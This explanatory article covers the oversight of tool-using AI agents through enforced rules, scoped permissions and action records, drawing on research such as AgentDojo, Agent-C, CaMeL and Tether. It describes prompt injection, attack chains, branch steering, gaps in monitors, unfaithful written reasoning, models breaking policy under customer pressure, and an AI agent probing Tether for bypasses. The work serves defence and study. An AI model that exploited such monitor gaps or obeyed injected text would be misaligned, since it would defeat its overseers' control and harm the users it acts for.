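# Execution Constraints, Scoped Permissions and Reversible Action Records in the Oversight of AI Agents

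## Agents that act, and what an overseer can inspect

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on other systems. A chatbot without tools can only write an answer, but an agent can look up an order, edit a file, move money or write to a customer, often in a long run of steps that nobody watches individually. To oversee an agent, the people responsible for its actions must be able to inspect and correct those steps. Much of this depends on ordinary software around the model: programs that enforce rules on what the agent does, permissions limited to what the task requires, and records that let someone reconstruct an action and, where possible, undo it.

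### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To make it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and an argument format, and then runs a loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this loop for developers building on its Claude models. The model reads the user's request and emits a tool call, which is a request to run a named operation with given arguments. Software outside the model runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the updated conversation and either emits another call or writes its final answer, which ends the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

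Ordinary code therefore always runs between the model's request and the operation, and whoever controls that code can check, hold or refuse a call. Sometimes that is someone other than the company that deployed the agent. For example, Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer usually learns of those calls only after they finish.

Suppose an employee of a software company asks the company's AI agent to renew one customer's subscription for a year. The agent makes four calls.

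| Tool call | Arguments | Result returned to the model | Change outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read record | Customer number | Name, email address, current plan, available plans, notes | None |
| Change plan | Customer number, annual plan | Confirmation | The billing database holds a new plan |
| Charge card | Customer number, 1,200 dollars | Payment reference | Money leaves the customer's account |
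| Send email | Customer's address, text of the message | Confirmation | A message reaches the customer's inbox |

The last column lists side effects, meaning changes that a tool call makes outside the agent's own working memory. Reading the record has none, although it brings text that other people wrote into the conversation. The last two columns can differ. If the connection to the payment service drops before the confirmation arrives, the model may receive an error for a charge that went through, and if it retries, the customer may pay twice. Because a result is only a report about a side effect, an overseer who wants to know whether 1,200 dollars moved has to check the payment account.

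### Credentials, connections and delegation

These tool calls work only if a program presents credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove its right to make a request. The software that runs the tools can hold the credentials without showing them to the model, which needs only each tool's description and result. An ordinary payment key does not show whether a request came from a clerk clicking a button or a model making a tool call.

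The customer database, the payment service and the mail system each have their own interface, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect such systems to an agent. Anthropic created MCP as an open standard and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

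The agent gets its tools through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. In the renewal, separate servers might provide access to the database, the payment service and the mail system. The application that runs the agent, which the MCP architecture page calls the host, opens a separate connection to each server, keeps the full conversation and enforces the rules on consent and security. Each server receives only the context it needs, so the mail server handles the email without any record of the charge.

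Under the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification, *Tools* (2026), each request includes credentials, and a server may list only the tools that a caller's credentials cover. A server can also respond to a call by requesting more input, such as the user's confirmation, before proceeding. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and it leaves the form of any approval to the application's developer.

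An MCP connection does not restrain much by itself. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, but Bolin points out that tools from MCP servers fall outside it and must enforce their own guardrails. Users also mix tools from several servers in one session, so a March post from Model Context Protocol (2026) treats risk as a property of the session rather than of any one server. For example, a tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends email may each be harmless alone but leak data when used together.

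Every run has a principal, the person, organisation or program on whose behalf the agent acts. In the renewal, the principal is the employee, who in turn acts for the company. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe responsibility as a chain that runs from a user through an agent and its tools to an outside service, possibly with a human approval along the way. The employee gives a one-sentence instruction in plain language to "renew for a year", which does not specify the plan, the price or the wording of the email. The agent fills those in from whatever it reads.

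In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or the notes in a customer record, so that the model acts on them as if its principal had given them. This works because a language model receives both instructions and data as text and has no formal way to tell them apart.

Agents need some of the instructions that arrive in data, so nobody can ban them all. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a tool's documentation, which has to change the agent's behaviour for the agent to use the tool. A note in the customer record that invoices go to the finance office is probably another. They distinguish a legitimate adjustment from an attack by where the text that prompted it came from and how far that text alters the task.

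### What shows and what stays hidden

Anyone with access to the software that runs the loop can read the four calls, their arguments and their results, in order. A trace is this ordered record together with any approvals and any decisions to allow or block a call. The database, the payment account and the mail log show the side effects. Nian and colleagues start from a case much like the renewal, in which an agent reads customer records and sends an email that discloses too much. The company then needs to know what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Because these questions are all about actions, Nian and colleagues ask for a record of the actions, not of every internal state of the model.

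An overseer at the company that runs an agent can follow a task from start to finish, while one at the model's supplier may see only fragments of it. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents and had to study each in isolation, because they had no reliable way to group requests into runs. They estimated that 73% of the calls had a human in the loop in some way. Claude made those judgements from the context around each call, and the researchers could not see any review that took place later in a customer's own systems.

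None of these records shows why the model chose the calls it did. If the customer's record lists several plans and the agent picks the annual one at 1,200 dollars, the trace contains the choice but not the reason for it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, but that text may not explain the choice, and sometimes the overseer cannot read it. In the Codex conversation that Bolin reproduces, the entry for reasoning holds a short summary and a block of encrypted content.

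Even when the full text of a model's reasoning is available, it may omit something that influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues from a review of earlier experiments that written reasoning frequently diverges from the computation behind the answer. In one of those experiments, researchers put a suggested answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the paper notes other researchers' caution that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem.

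The same thing happens without a planted hint. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour on ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. One prompt was a request for a story about two shows from a list of 14. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's fame. When the researchers moved the title from the top of the list to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses. An agent choosing among subscription plans could likewise be swayed by their order and record a sensible reason that doesn't mention it.

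Looking inside the model did not help much either. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI system three tools that read a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The models were fairly small and the tools could only read their activity, so the finding may not carry over to other methods. Written reasoning still has some value, and Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using it for communication and monitoring, with further checks before treating it as an explanation. The more dependable way to find a cause is to change one thing in the prompt and run the model many times. An overseer could test the renewal this way, but only with simulated tools, because every live rerun would charge the card.

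### What each measure is for

Since actions are so much easier to inspect than reasons, it makes sense to put the controls on actions.

An execution constraint is a rule that forbids certain agent actions and is enforced by software outside the model. For example, a company might forbid its agents to charge more than $1,500 without a person's approval, regardless of who asks or what the model concludes. The written set of these rules is called the policy, and a component called a reference monitor checks every action against it before the action takes effect.

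Such a rule would not stop the agent from charging another customer 900 dollars. To prevent that, the company has to decide what this agent may do on this task. A permission allows the agent to directly perform an operation on a resource, and its scope sets the limits. For the renewal, the agent needs to read one customer's record, change that customer's plan, make a single charge of 1,200 dollars and send one email to the address on file.

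The agent can follow all of these constraints and still be wrong. For example, the customer may have cancelled by phone the day before, and nobody updated the record. The company then needs a trace to find out what happened and some means of recovery to correct what it can. It can switch the plan back and refund the 1,200 dollars, but it cannot unsend an email that the customer has already read.

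### AgentDojo

Many experiments on these controls use the same test environment, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It measures how well agents do their work and resist prompt injection when their tools return text that outsiders could have written. It simulates a bank, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency, and an office workspace with email, calendar and file storage. Each setting has invented data and tools that read or change it, with 74 tools across the four.

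A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill described in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account, and the environment places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have put it. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Within each setting, every user task meets every injection task, which gives

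$$\underbrace{40 \times 6}_{\text{workspace}} + \underbrace{21 \times 5}_{\text{Slack}} + \underbrace{20 \times 7}_{\text{travel}} + \underbrace{16 \times 9}_{\text{banking}} = 629$$

security cases. By the time of *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the number of combinations had passed 900.

Experimenters run the user tasks with and without injected instructions and report three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without any side effect the attacker wanted. The targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. The figures need to be read together because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but complete no user tasks.

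Fixed code scores each run by comparing the simulated accounts, inboxes and calendars before and after. For user tasks, it also looks at the agent's answer. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. They meant the environment to grow, with new attacks written against particular defences. What a low attack success rate shows therefore depends on the attacks used. None of the three figures measures whether anyone could later reconstruct a run or reverse a payment, so AgentDojo tests constraints and permissions much more than records and recovery.

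## Rules enforced outside the model

A company that wants its agent never to charge more than $1,500 without approval can write that rule into the prompt. It can also rely on a trained disposition by choosing a model trained to be careful with other people's money. Or it can make the rule an execution constraint by putting it in the code between the model and the payment service. Prompts and training affect how often the model requests a forbidden charge, and the code determines what happens to those requests.

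### Prompted rules and enforced rules

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared the two approaches using a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. The proxy had a registry of 507 tools, each labelled with an area such as payments or analytics, and every agent had a signed token that stated its role. When an agent requested the list of tools, the proxy returned only those the agent's role covered. It checked the role again on every call, in case the model named a tool it had never been shown.

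Uppala then wrote 200 requests that pushed an agent towards a tool outside its role. The table gives the share of requests on which each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | All tools visible, no rule | All tools visible, rule in the prompt | Proxy filters the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

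Nobody had told the models behind the 48.5% to 68.5% figures which tools were off limits, so those figures don't measure disobedience. It is fairer to compare the prompt, at 4% to 37%, with the proxy, at zero. The proxy's rate would be zero by design for any model, because it refuses the call whatever the model chooses.

The prompt probably did worse here than it would in normal use, because Uppala required the models to call a tool every time and they could not decline. In a separate test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the rule only in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call on 99% of these requests, Qwen on 35% and Llama on 13%. A prompt can therefore work well with one model and badly with another, so a company would have to test each new model.

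The proxy never refused a permitted call, but its effect on harmless tasks was mixed. The success rate rose from 73.6% to 82.1% for Llama and fell from 59.3% to 48.6% for Qwen. The proxy's protection also assumes that whoever issues the tokens is trustworthy, that nobody has tampered with the registry, and that the agent cannot pass work to another agent with broader permissions. The proxy sorts tools by area and ignores their arguments, so an agent with a payments role could still charge the wrong customer.

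### Anderson's conditions

Enforcement code is of little use if the agent can get around it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed an early version of this problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even though some of them might write hostile programs. The study proposed a reference monitor that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. It required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run always, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

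A monitor for the renewal agent would not be tamper-proof if the agent had a file-editing tool that could edit the policy. It would not always run if the agent could reach the payment service without going through it. Codex has a similar gap because tools from MCP servers run outside its sandbox.

Anderson included the size condition because the system's security depends entirely on the monitor, so if people cannot establish that the monitor works in every case, they have no basis for calling the system secure. A short program that compares amounts and customer numbers could meet this standard, but a second language model that judges each call could not, at least with current methods, because nobody can test it completely. The model may still be useful as an extra check.

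Anderson applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. Counting the operating system as the monitor didn't satisfy the conditions either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

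Even a perfect monitor cannot enforce some rules. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that track a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can observe only one run of the program, and only what has already happened in that run.

Let $\sigma$ be a run, $\sigma[..i]$ its first $i$ steps, and $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ the statement that the run obeys the rule. To be enforceable, the rule must apply to each run separately, without reference to what happens in other runs. Violations must also be final. If a finite run $\tau$ has broken the rule, no continuation can repair it:

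$$\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall\sigma:\ \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma)$$

And every violation must show up after a finite number of steps:

$$\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i:\ \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i])$$

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider proved that a monitor of this type cannot enforce any other kind of rule.

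The monitor can enforce the rule "no charge without an earlier approval for the same customer and amount" on the renewal agent. It can recognise an unapproved charge when the model requests it and stop the run before the charge is made.

A monitor can't enforce the rule "Every charge is followed by a confirmation email." Just after the charge, no email has been sent, but the next step could send it, so the violation isn't final. Stopping the run there would guarantee that the customer never got the email. Schneider gives a similar example of a seller who has taken a payment. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything else before delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver.

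Adding a deadline turns the email rule into a safety property. If the email must go out within ten minutes, the violation is final once that time passes without it being sent. A monitor still cannot enforce the rule, because stopping the agent does not prevent the deadline from passing.

Developers can sometimes get most of what they want by turning an obligation into a precondition. For example, the monitor could block the charge until the billing database confirms the new plan, so nobody pays for a plan they don't have. A monitor that can also take actions, such as sending a standard email after each charge, can enforce more rules than a monitor that can only stop a run.

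The monitor must also recognise the operations its rules mention. Schneider points out that a ban on sending messages works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending one. A company that restricts its agent's email tool might forget that a calendar invitation also carries text to a customer.

### Four kinds of rule

A monitor can base its decisions on everything that has happened so far in the run. According to Basin et al. (2012), the rules that Schneider's monitors can enforce include history-based access rules, which allow or refuse an action based on what came before it. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, sort rules for agents into four kinds by what information the monitor needs.

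| What the rule depends on | Example for the renewal agent | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The current call alone | Never charge more than 1,500 dollars | The arguments of the call |
| Relations to earlier events | Email only an address that the customer lookup returned | Earlier calls and their results |
| Elapsed time | Charge only if the approval is less than 24 hours old | Earlier events with reliable times |
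| The meaning of text | Never promise the customer a discount | A judgement about what the email says |

Rules on the current call are the simplest to write. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In its example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If he isn't, the agent has to ask the user to confirm, which protects the user if the agent picks a different Bob. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a preset action or have a language model re-examine the plan, though the last response returns the decision to a model.

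In tests with agents that write and run code, AgentSpec rules stopped over 90% of unsafe executions and added only milliseconds of delay. A rule is only as reliable as the information it checks. For example, if a rule checks whether someone is a family member, somebody has to keep the list of family members up to date.

Rules about meaning are the hardest to enforce with a small, testable program. Kekatos and colleagues tested monitoring on R-Judge, a set of agent records that its creators had labelled safe or unsafe. Their rules, based on types of action, flagged 71 of the 301 unsafe records and 44 of the 270 safe ones. In most of the unsafe records, the harm was in the content of the text, such as bad advice or a leaked secret.

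### An approval rule on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues write the rule "no destructive action without a prior approval" as

$$\Box\,\forall a.\ \bigl(\mathit{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\mathit{approved}(a)\bigr)$$

The square means "at every point in the run" and the diamond means "at some earlier point". So whenever a destructive action $a$ occurs, an approval of $a$ must already be in the trace.

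They applied this rule, and matching rules for other risky actions, to STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks. Each attack is a chain of tool calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful step. Chain 395 searches a database, reads an entry, confirms it for deletion, and deletes it. The first two calls only read data, so the software drops them and keeps two events, *approval(395)* and then *destructive(395)*. Because the approval comes before the deletion, the monitor doesn't flag the chain. Chain 0 leaves a single event, *export(0)*, which records data leaving the system. No approval precedes it, so the export version of the rule flags it.

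The software missed chain 395, which is an attack, like every chain in STAC. It recognised the approval by the name of a tool that the agent itself had called, and it recorded only the chain's number, not what the approval covered. In practice, a company would want a person to give the approval and to name the exact item being approved.

In the main experiment, which used AgentDojo, Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o through an existing monitoring program called MonPoly, without running any agent. They used five rules of the same form, which required earlier approval for deleting things, disabling protections, making payments, sending data out and changing settings.

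The rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks and 36 of the 123 harmless runs, a false-positive rate of 29.3%. Results varied a lot by setting.

| Setting | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All four | 70.1% | 29.3% |

In banking, the rules caught nearly every attack but also flagged most of the legitimate work, because a banking agent's normal job is to move money. Even the overall false-alarm rate is far too high for automatic blocking. If one run in a thousand were a successful attack, these rules would raise roughly 400 false alarms for each attack they caught. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using them only to select runs for human review.

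Most of the imprecision arises because none of the 6,899 recorded runs contains a user approval. AgentDojo gives the agent a single message from the user and then lets it run, so the user has no chance to approve anything. The condition "without a prior approval" was therefore always true, and the rules flagged every action of a risky type, just as a list of keywords would have.

The recordings also have no timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues could not use them to test rules about elapsed time. They wrote their own short logs instead, and the monitor allowed an export 12 hours after the user's consent but flagged the same export after 48 hours. This shows that the monitor can apply such a rule, but not how often the rule would help.

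Some existing recordings include approvals. τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, has a policy requiring the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 1,039 of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave permission before the agent made a change. τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, though, so it can't show how many an approval rule would catch. Kekatos and colleagues propose a list of fields that future benchmarks should record.

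The rules became more precise where the recordings contained useful history. In two banking runs, one legitimate and one an attack, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The payee's account number appears among the past transactions in the legitimate run but only in the text of an email in the attack, so a rule that checks only the final call cannot distinguish them. When Kekatos and colleagues changed the payment rule to flag only payees that the account had never dealt with, it flagged 6 of 25 harmless banking runs instead of 11, but detection fell by about nine percentage points, to 70.0%.

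One attack got past a simple version of this payee rule in 94% of the runs the rule had flagged. A stricter version, which accepts a payee only if the agent's own lookup returned it, withstood the same attack and flagged the same number of harmless runs.

These results measure detection after the fact. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% one fired at that call, so a live monitor could have intervened. The recordings can't show what the agent would have done after an intervention.

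### Checking sequences as the agent works

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested a live monitor called Agent-C. Developers write rules about the order of calls with words such as "Before" and "After". The approval rule for the renewal agent would look roughly like this:

$$\mathrm{Before}\bigl(\mathit{charge}(c, m),\ \mathit{True},\ \mathit{approve}(c', m'),\ c = c' \wedge m = m'\bigr)$$

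Any charge of amount $m$ to customer $c$ requires an earlier approval for the same customer and amount. "True" means that the rule covers all charges.

When the model proposes a call $e$, Agent-C adds it to the trace $\tau$ and asks whether the trace and the rules $\Psi$ can both hold:

$$[\![\tau \cdot e]\!] \wedge [\![\Psi]\!] \ \text{ is satisfiable}$$

Agent-C checks a tool call with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. In effect, the solver searches for a way to continue the run that obeys every rule. If none exists, the call never reaches the tool and the model has to try again. Agent-C can have an open model regenerate only the faulty part of a call, but it has to prompt a commercial model again from the start because it can't access the model's inner workings.

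Agent-C can also enforce a rule like "after every charge, send an email", but only in a limited sense. It allows the charge because an email could still follow. If the model then tries to finish without sending one, the solver finds no valid ending and Agent-C marks the run as ending in error. The error flags the omission, but the customer has already paid and has no email. The guarantee that Kamath and colleagues prove covers only runs that end in a "safe" state, so Schneider's limit still applies.

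Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The unrestricted agents had the company's policy in their prompts.

| Tasks and model | Followed the policy: unrestricted | Followed the policy: Agent-C | Completed the task within policy: unrestricted | Completed the task within policy: Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
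| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

These models were much stronger than the ones Uppala tested, but they still broke the written policy on about 30% of airline tasks with ordinary simulated customers. In a further 17 retail tasks, a simulated customer pressed for something the policy forbade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29.4% of these tasks when unrestricted and in none with Agent-C.

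The 100% figures measure compliance with the same rules that Agent-C enforces, so they are less impressive than they look. The gains in completed tasks are more informative, because they show that blocking calls did not stop the agents from finishing their work. Part of these gains comes from the scoring, which counts an unrestricted agent as failing if it finished the task but broke a rule.

Kamath and colleagues also ran AgentSpec on the same tasks with smaller open models. With Qwen3-32B, agents followed the retail policy in 84.1% of runs under AgentSpec, compared with 37.7% without restrictions. On the airline tasks, agents completed 38.7% of the work under AgentSpec and 35.8% under Agent-C. An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds under Agent-C and 333 seconds without restrictions.

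A company would want to examine two weak points. Agent-C's rules can use live data, for example to check that a refund goes to the original payment method, but its design assumes that no other process changes that data in the meantime. If clerks and other agents use the same database, someone could cancel a subscription between the check and the charge. The other weak point is the user's approval. Kamath and colleagues recorded it through an extra tool, which the agent itself apparently calls, so the monitor may be relying on the agent's report that the user agreed.

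### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

In all of these systems, a single model both reads untrusted text and chooses the calls. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, gives these jobs to two different models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and extracts facts from it, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. For the renewal, the plan might look like this:

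```
record  = read_record(customer=4417)
price   = ask_quarantined_model("Price of the annual plan?", record)
address = ask_quarantined_model("Customer's email address?", record)
change_plan(customer=4417, plan="annual")
charge_card(customer=4417, amount=price)
send_email(to=address, text="Your plan has been renewed.")
```

Suppose an outsider has planted an instruction in the customer's notes to refund another account. The privileged model never reads the notes, so the instruction can't add a refund to the plan, but the notes could still corrupt the price or the address. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and values computed from it inherit those labels. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or blocks the call. For example, the company could require the amount of any charge to come from its official price list.

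According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), separating the models stops an attacker from controlling which calls run, and labelling the data stops an attacker from controlling what goes into them. Both protections have limits. Untrusted data can't add branches to a plan, but it can influence which one runs. For example, if the plan is to charge the annual price when the record shows an annual customer and the monthly price otherwise, text in the record can influence which price is charged. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, finds the same thing there.

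CaMeL also works less well when the instructions for the task are in the untrusted material. If the employee says "do what the customer asks in her latest email", the privileged model can't write the plan, because it isn't allowed to read the email.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). A later experiment suggests a greater loss in performance. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 other cases, the plan passed the checks but didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger planning model would probably reduce these failures. In at least 17 cases, CaMeL blocked a harmless task. The experiment did not include an undefended agent for comparison, so it's unclear how many of the 48 failures CaMeL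 caused.

Rules enforced outside the model probably cannot avoid blocking some harmless work. Whether information has leaked depends partly on what would have happened in other runs, so Schneider's monitors cannot enforce "no leaks" exactly. They have to enforce a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless runs.

CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily express rules about order or about things that must eventually happen. Since the plan exists before anything runs, Nikolaou and colleagues added a step that checks it in advance. Their system, CaMeLoT, models all the paths the plan could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends that path back to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a simulated security team, such as one that opens an incident ticket and never closes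 it. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

Checking the plan avoids part of Schneider's limit, which applies to monitors that observe only the past. CaMeLoT could reject a renewal plan if any path through it charges the card without a later call to send the email. It could not ensure that the call succeeds, so the customer might still not get the email if the mail server is down.

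## What it means to verify a constraint

Suppose the company tells its customers that a verified rule stops its agent from charging more than 1,500 dollars without approval. "Verified" could mean at least five things here, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

| Claim | For the renewal agent | How people can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy implies the stated safety property | No sequence of calls that the rules allow contains an unapproved charge above 1,500 dollars | Proof |
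| The engine applies the policy correctly | The program that reads the rules refuses what they forbid | Proof or testing |
| Every relevant effect passes through the engine | The agent has no other way to move money | Mostly testing |
| The property is what people wanted | 1,500 dollars is the right limit, and "approval" means approval by a person | Judgement |
| An outsider can confirm that this engine ran | The customer's bank can check without trusting the company | Attestation or cryptographic proof |

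*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that Google DeepMind published in November 2026. The monitor has unusually strong evidence for some of these claims and none for others.

### A trial run for each command

The renewal agent has four tools, so a monitor can read the amount of a charge directly from the call. A coding agent types commands into a terminal, and a short command can start a script that reads files and contacts servers without the command's text showing it. Tether therefore runs each command in isolation first and judges it by its effects.

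The command runs in a temporary layer on top of the real file system. It can read the real files, but its changes go into a scratch directory. A tracing program records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to a network. A local proxy holds any outgoing network request. Tether uses the system calls and the proxy's log to infer a list of abstract actions, which can be of eleven kinds, such as "copy this file to that one" or "upload this file to that server". Tether forwards the requests and keeps the file changes only if the policy permits every action so far. Otherwise, it discards them.

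The policy can take history into account because Tether attaches a sensitivity label to every file. The user sets the initial labels and Tether updates them. Copying a file also copies its label to the destination. When the agent reads a file, Tether adds the file's label to the agent's context (everything the model has seen in the run), because anything the agent writes afterwards might derive from that file.

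In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent may read a sensitive inventory file for local checks and may upload status reports to an outside site, but the inventory must not leave the company. A simple policy allows uploads only of files labeled Public. The agent then issues three commands.

| Command | Action that Tether infers | Label of the report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Upload from the report to the site | Public | Allow |
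| Copy the inventory over the report | Copy from the inventory to the report | Changes from Public to Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report | Upload from the report to the site | Sensitive | Deny |

The two upload commands are identical, so a monitor that checked each command alone would have to treat them the same way. Tether can distinguish them because the report's label has changed. The rule still works if the inventory passes through several temporary files, because each copy keeps the label.

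### From the policy to the property

Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy language in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. For their experiments, they wrote a policy with 24 rules and four ascending levels of confidentiality (Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret). They then proved seven invariants, which are properties that hold after any number of allowed actions.

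One of these is that secret data never enters the agent's context. Let $T_0$ be the confidentiality of the context at the start, let $T_n$ be its confidentiality after $n$ allowed actions, and let $\sqsubseteq$ mean "no more confidential than". Part of the invariant is

$$T_0 \sqsubseteq \mathit{Sensitive} \;\Rightarrow\; T_n \sqsubseteq \mathit{Sensitive}$$

This holds because only two actions can change the context's label, reading a file and receiving data from the network. Each sets the label to the higher of its current level and the source's level. The policy denies both actions when the source is Secret, so no single allowed action can raise the context to Secret, and by induction no sequence of them can either. The full invariant also covers indirect routes, so the contents of a secret file can't reach the context through a copy.

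A language model drafted the proofs, but nobody has to trust the model, because Lean checks every step. The result covers runs of any length and any initial labels, which testing could not do. But it applies only to labels and abstract actions, so it doesn't protect a file of passwords that nobody has labeled Secret.

### From the policy to the engine

A proof about a policy helps only if the program that enforces the policy satisfies the proof's assumptions. Tether runs the same Lean definitions that the proofs are about, so there is no separate implementation that could differ from them, although users still have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime. Sistla and colleagues proved general facts about how the engine combines rules, for example that adding a permissive rule can never override a denial, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a denied action leaves all labels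 unchanged.

Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, takes another approach. In Cedar, the limit on the renewal agent's charges could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"renewals",
  action == Action::"ChargeCard",
  resource
) when { context.amount <= 1500 };
```

Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits. Its developers wrote a Lean model of the language and a separate, faster engine in the programming language Rust. They use differential testing, giving both the same inputs and checking that the answers match. The proofs apply to the model, so confidence in the engine that companies use also depends on these tests. Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could do the same where speed matters.

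This seems like a reasonable tradeoff for a payment rule, since a disagreement between two short programs is fairly easy to find by testing. The more important difference is what the proofs can cover. Cedar's verified analyser can check a policy's behaviour only on single requests, because Cedar evaluates each request in isolation. A Cedar policy that allowed the first upload in the example would also allow the second. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, adds rules about earlier events, but it keeps no labels on files, so each rule must specify the chain of copies it is meant to catch.

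### From system calls to actions

All of Tether's proofs assume that its list of abstract actions includes everything relevant that the command did. Nobody has proved this. A proof would need a mathematical description of the operating system and of every program the agent might run. Even with that description, no general method can work out exactly which inputs influenced a program's output.

Tether avoids part of this problem by treating any file a script writes as a copy of the files it read earlier, even if they are unrelated. This can cause false alarms, but Tether won't miss a flow if it detects both the read and the write. But Linux has many ways to move data between files, and Tether has to detect each of them.

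Sistla and colleagues tested this link by fuzzing, or running a program on many randomly generated inputs. Their generator creates a random network of file operations, so the correct list of abstract actions is known in advance. It then turns the operations into a real shell script, randomly choosing one of the ways Linux can carry out each step. Tether runs the script, and the testers compare its decision and final labels with the correct ones.

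They also had an AI agent try to get past the monitor on ten small tasks. Both tests exposed gaps, and the agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether as the researchers fixed those gaps. This is decent evidence, but it can't rule out a gap that neither the generator nor the agent found. A second AI model discarded any command that fell outside what Tether is designed to handle, so the zero success rate applies only to the remaining commands.

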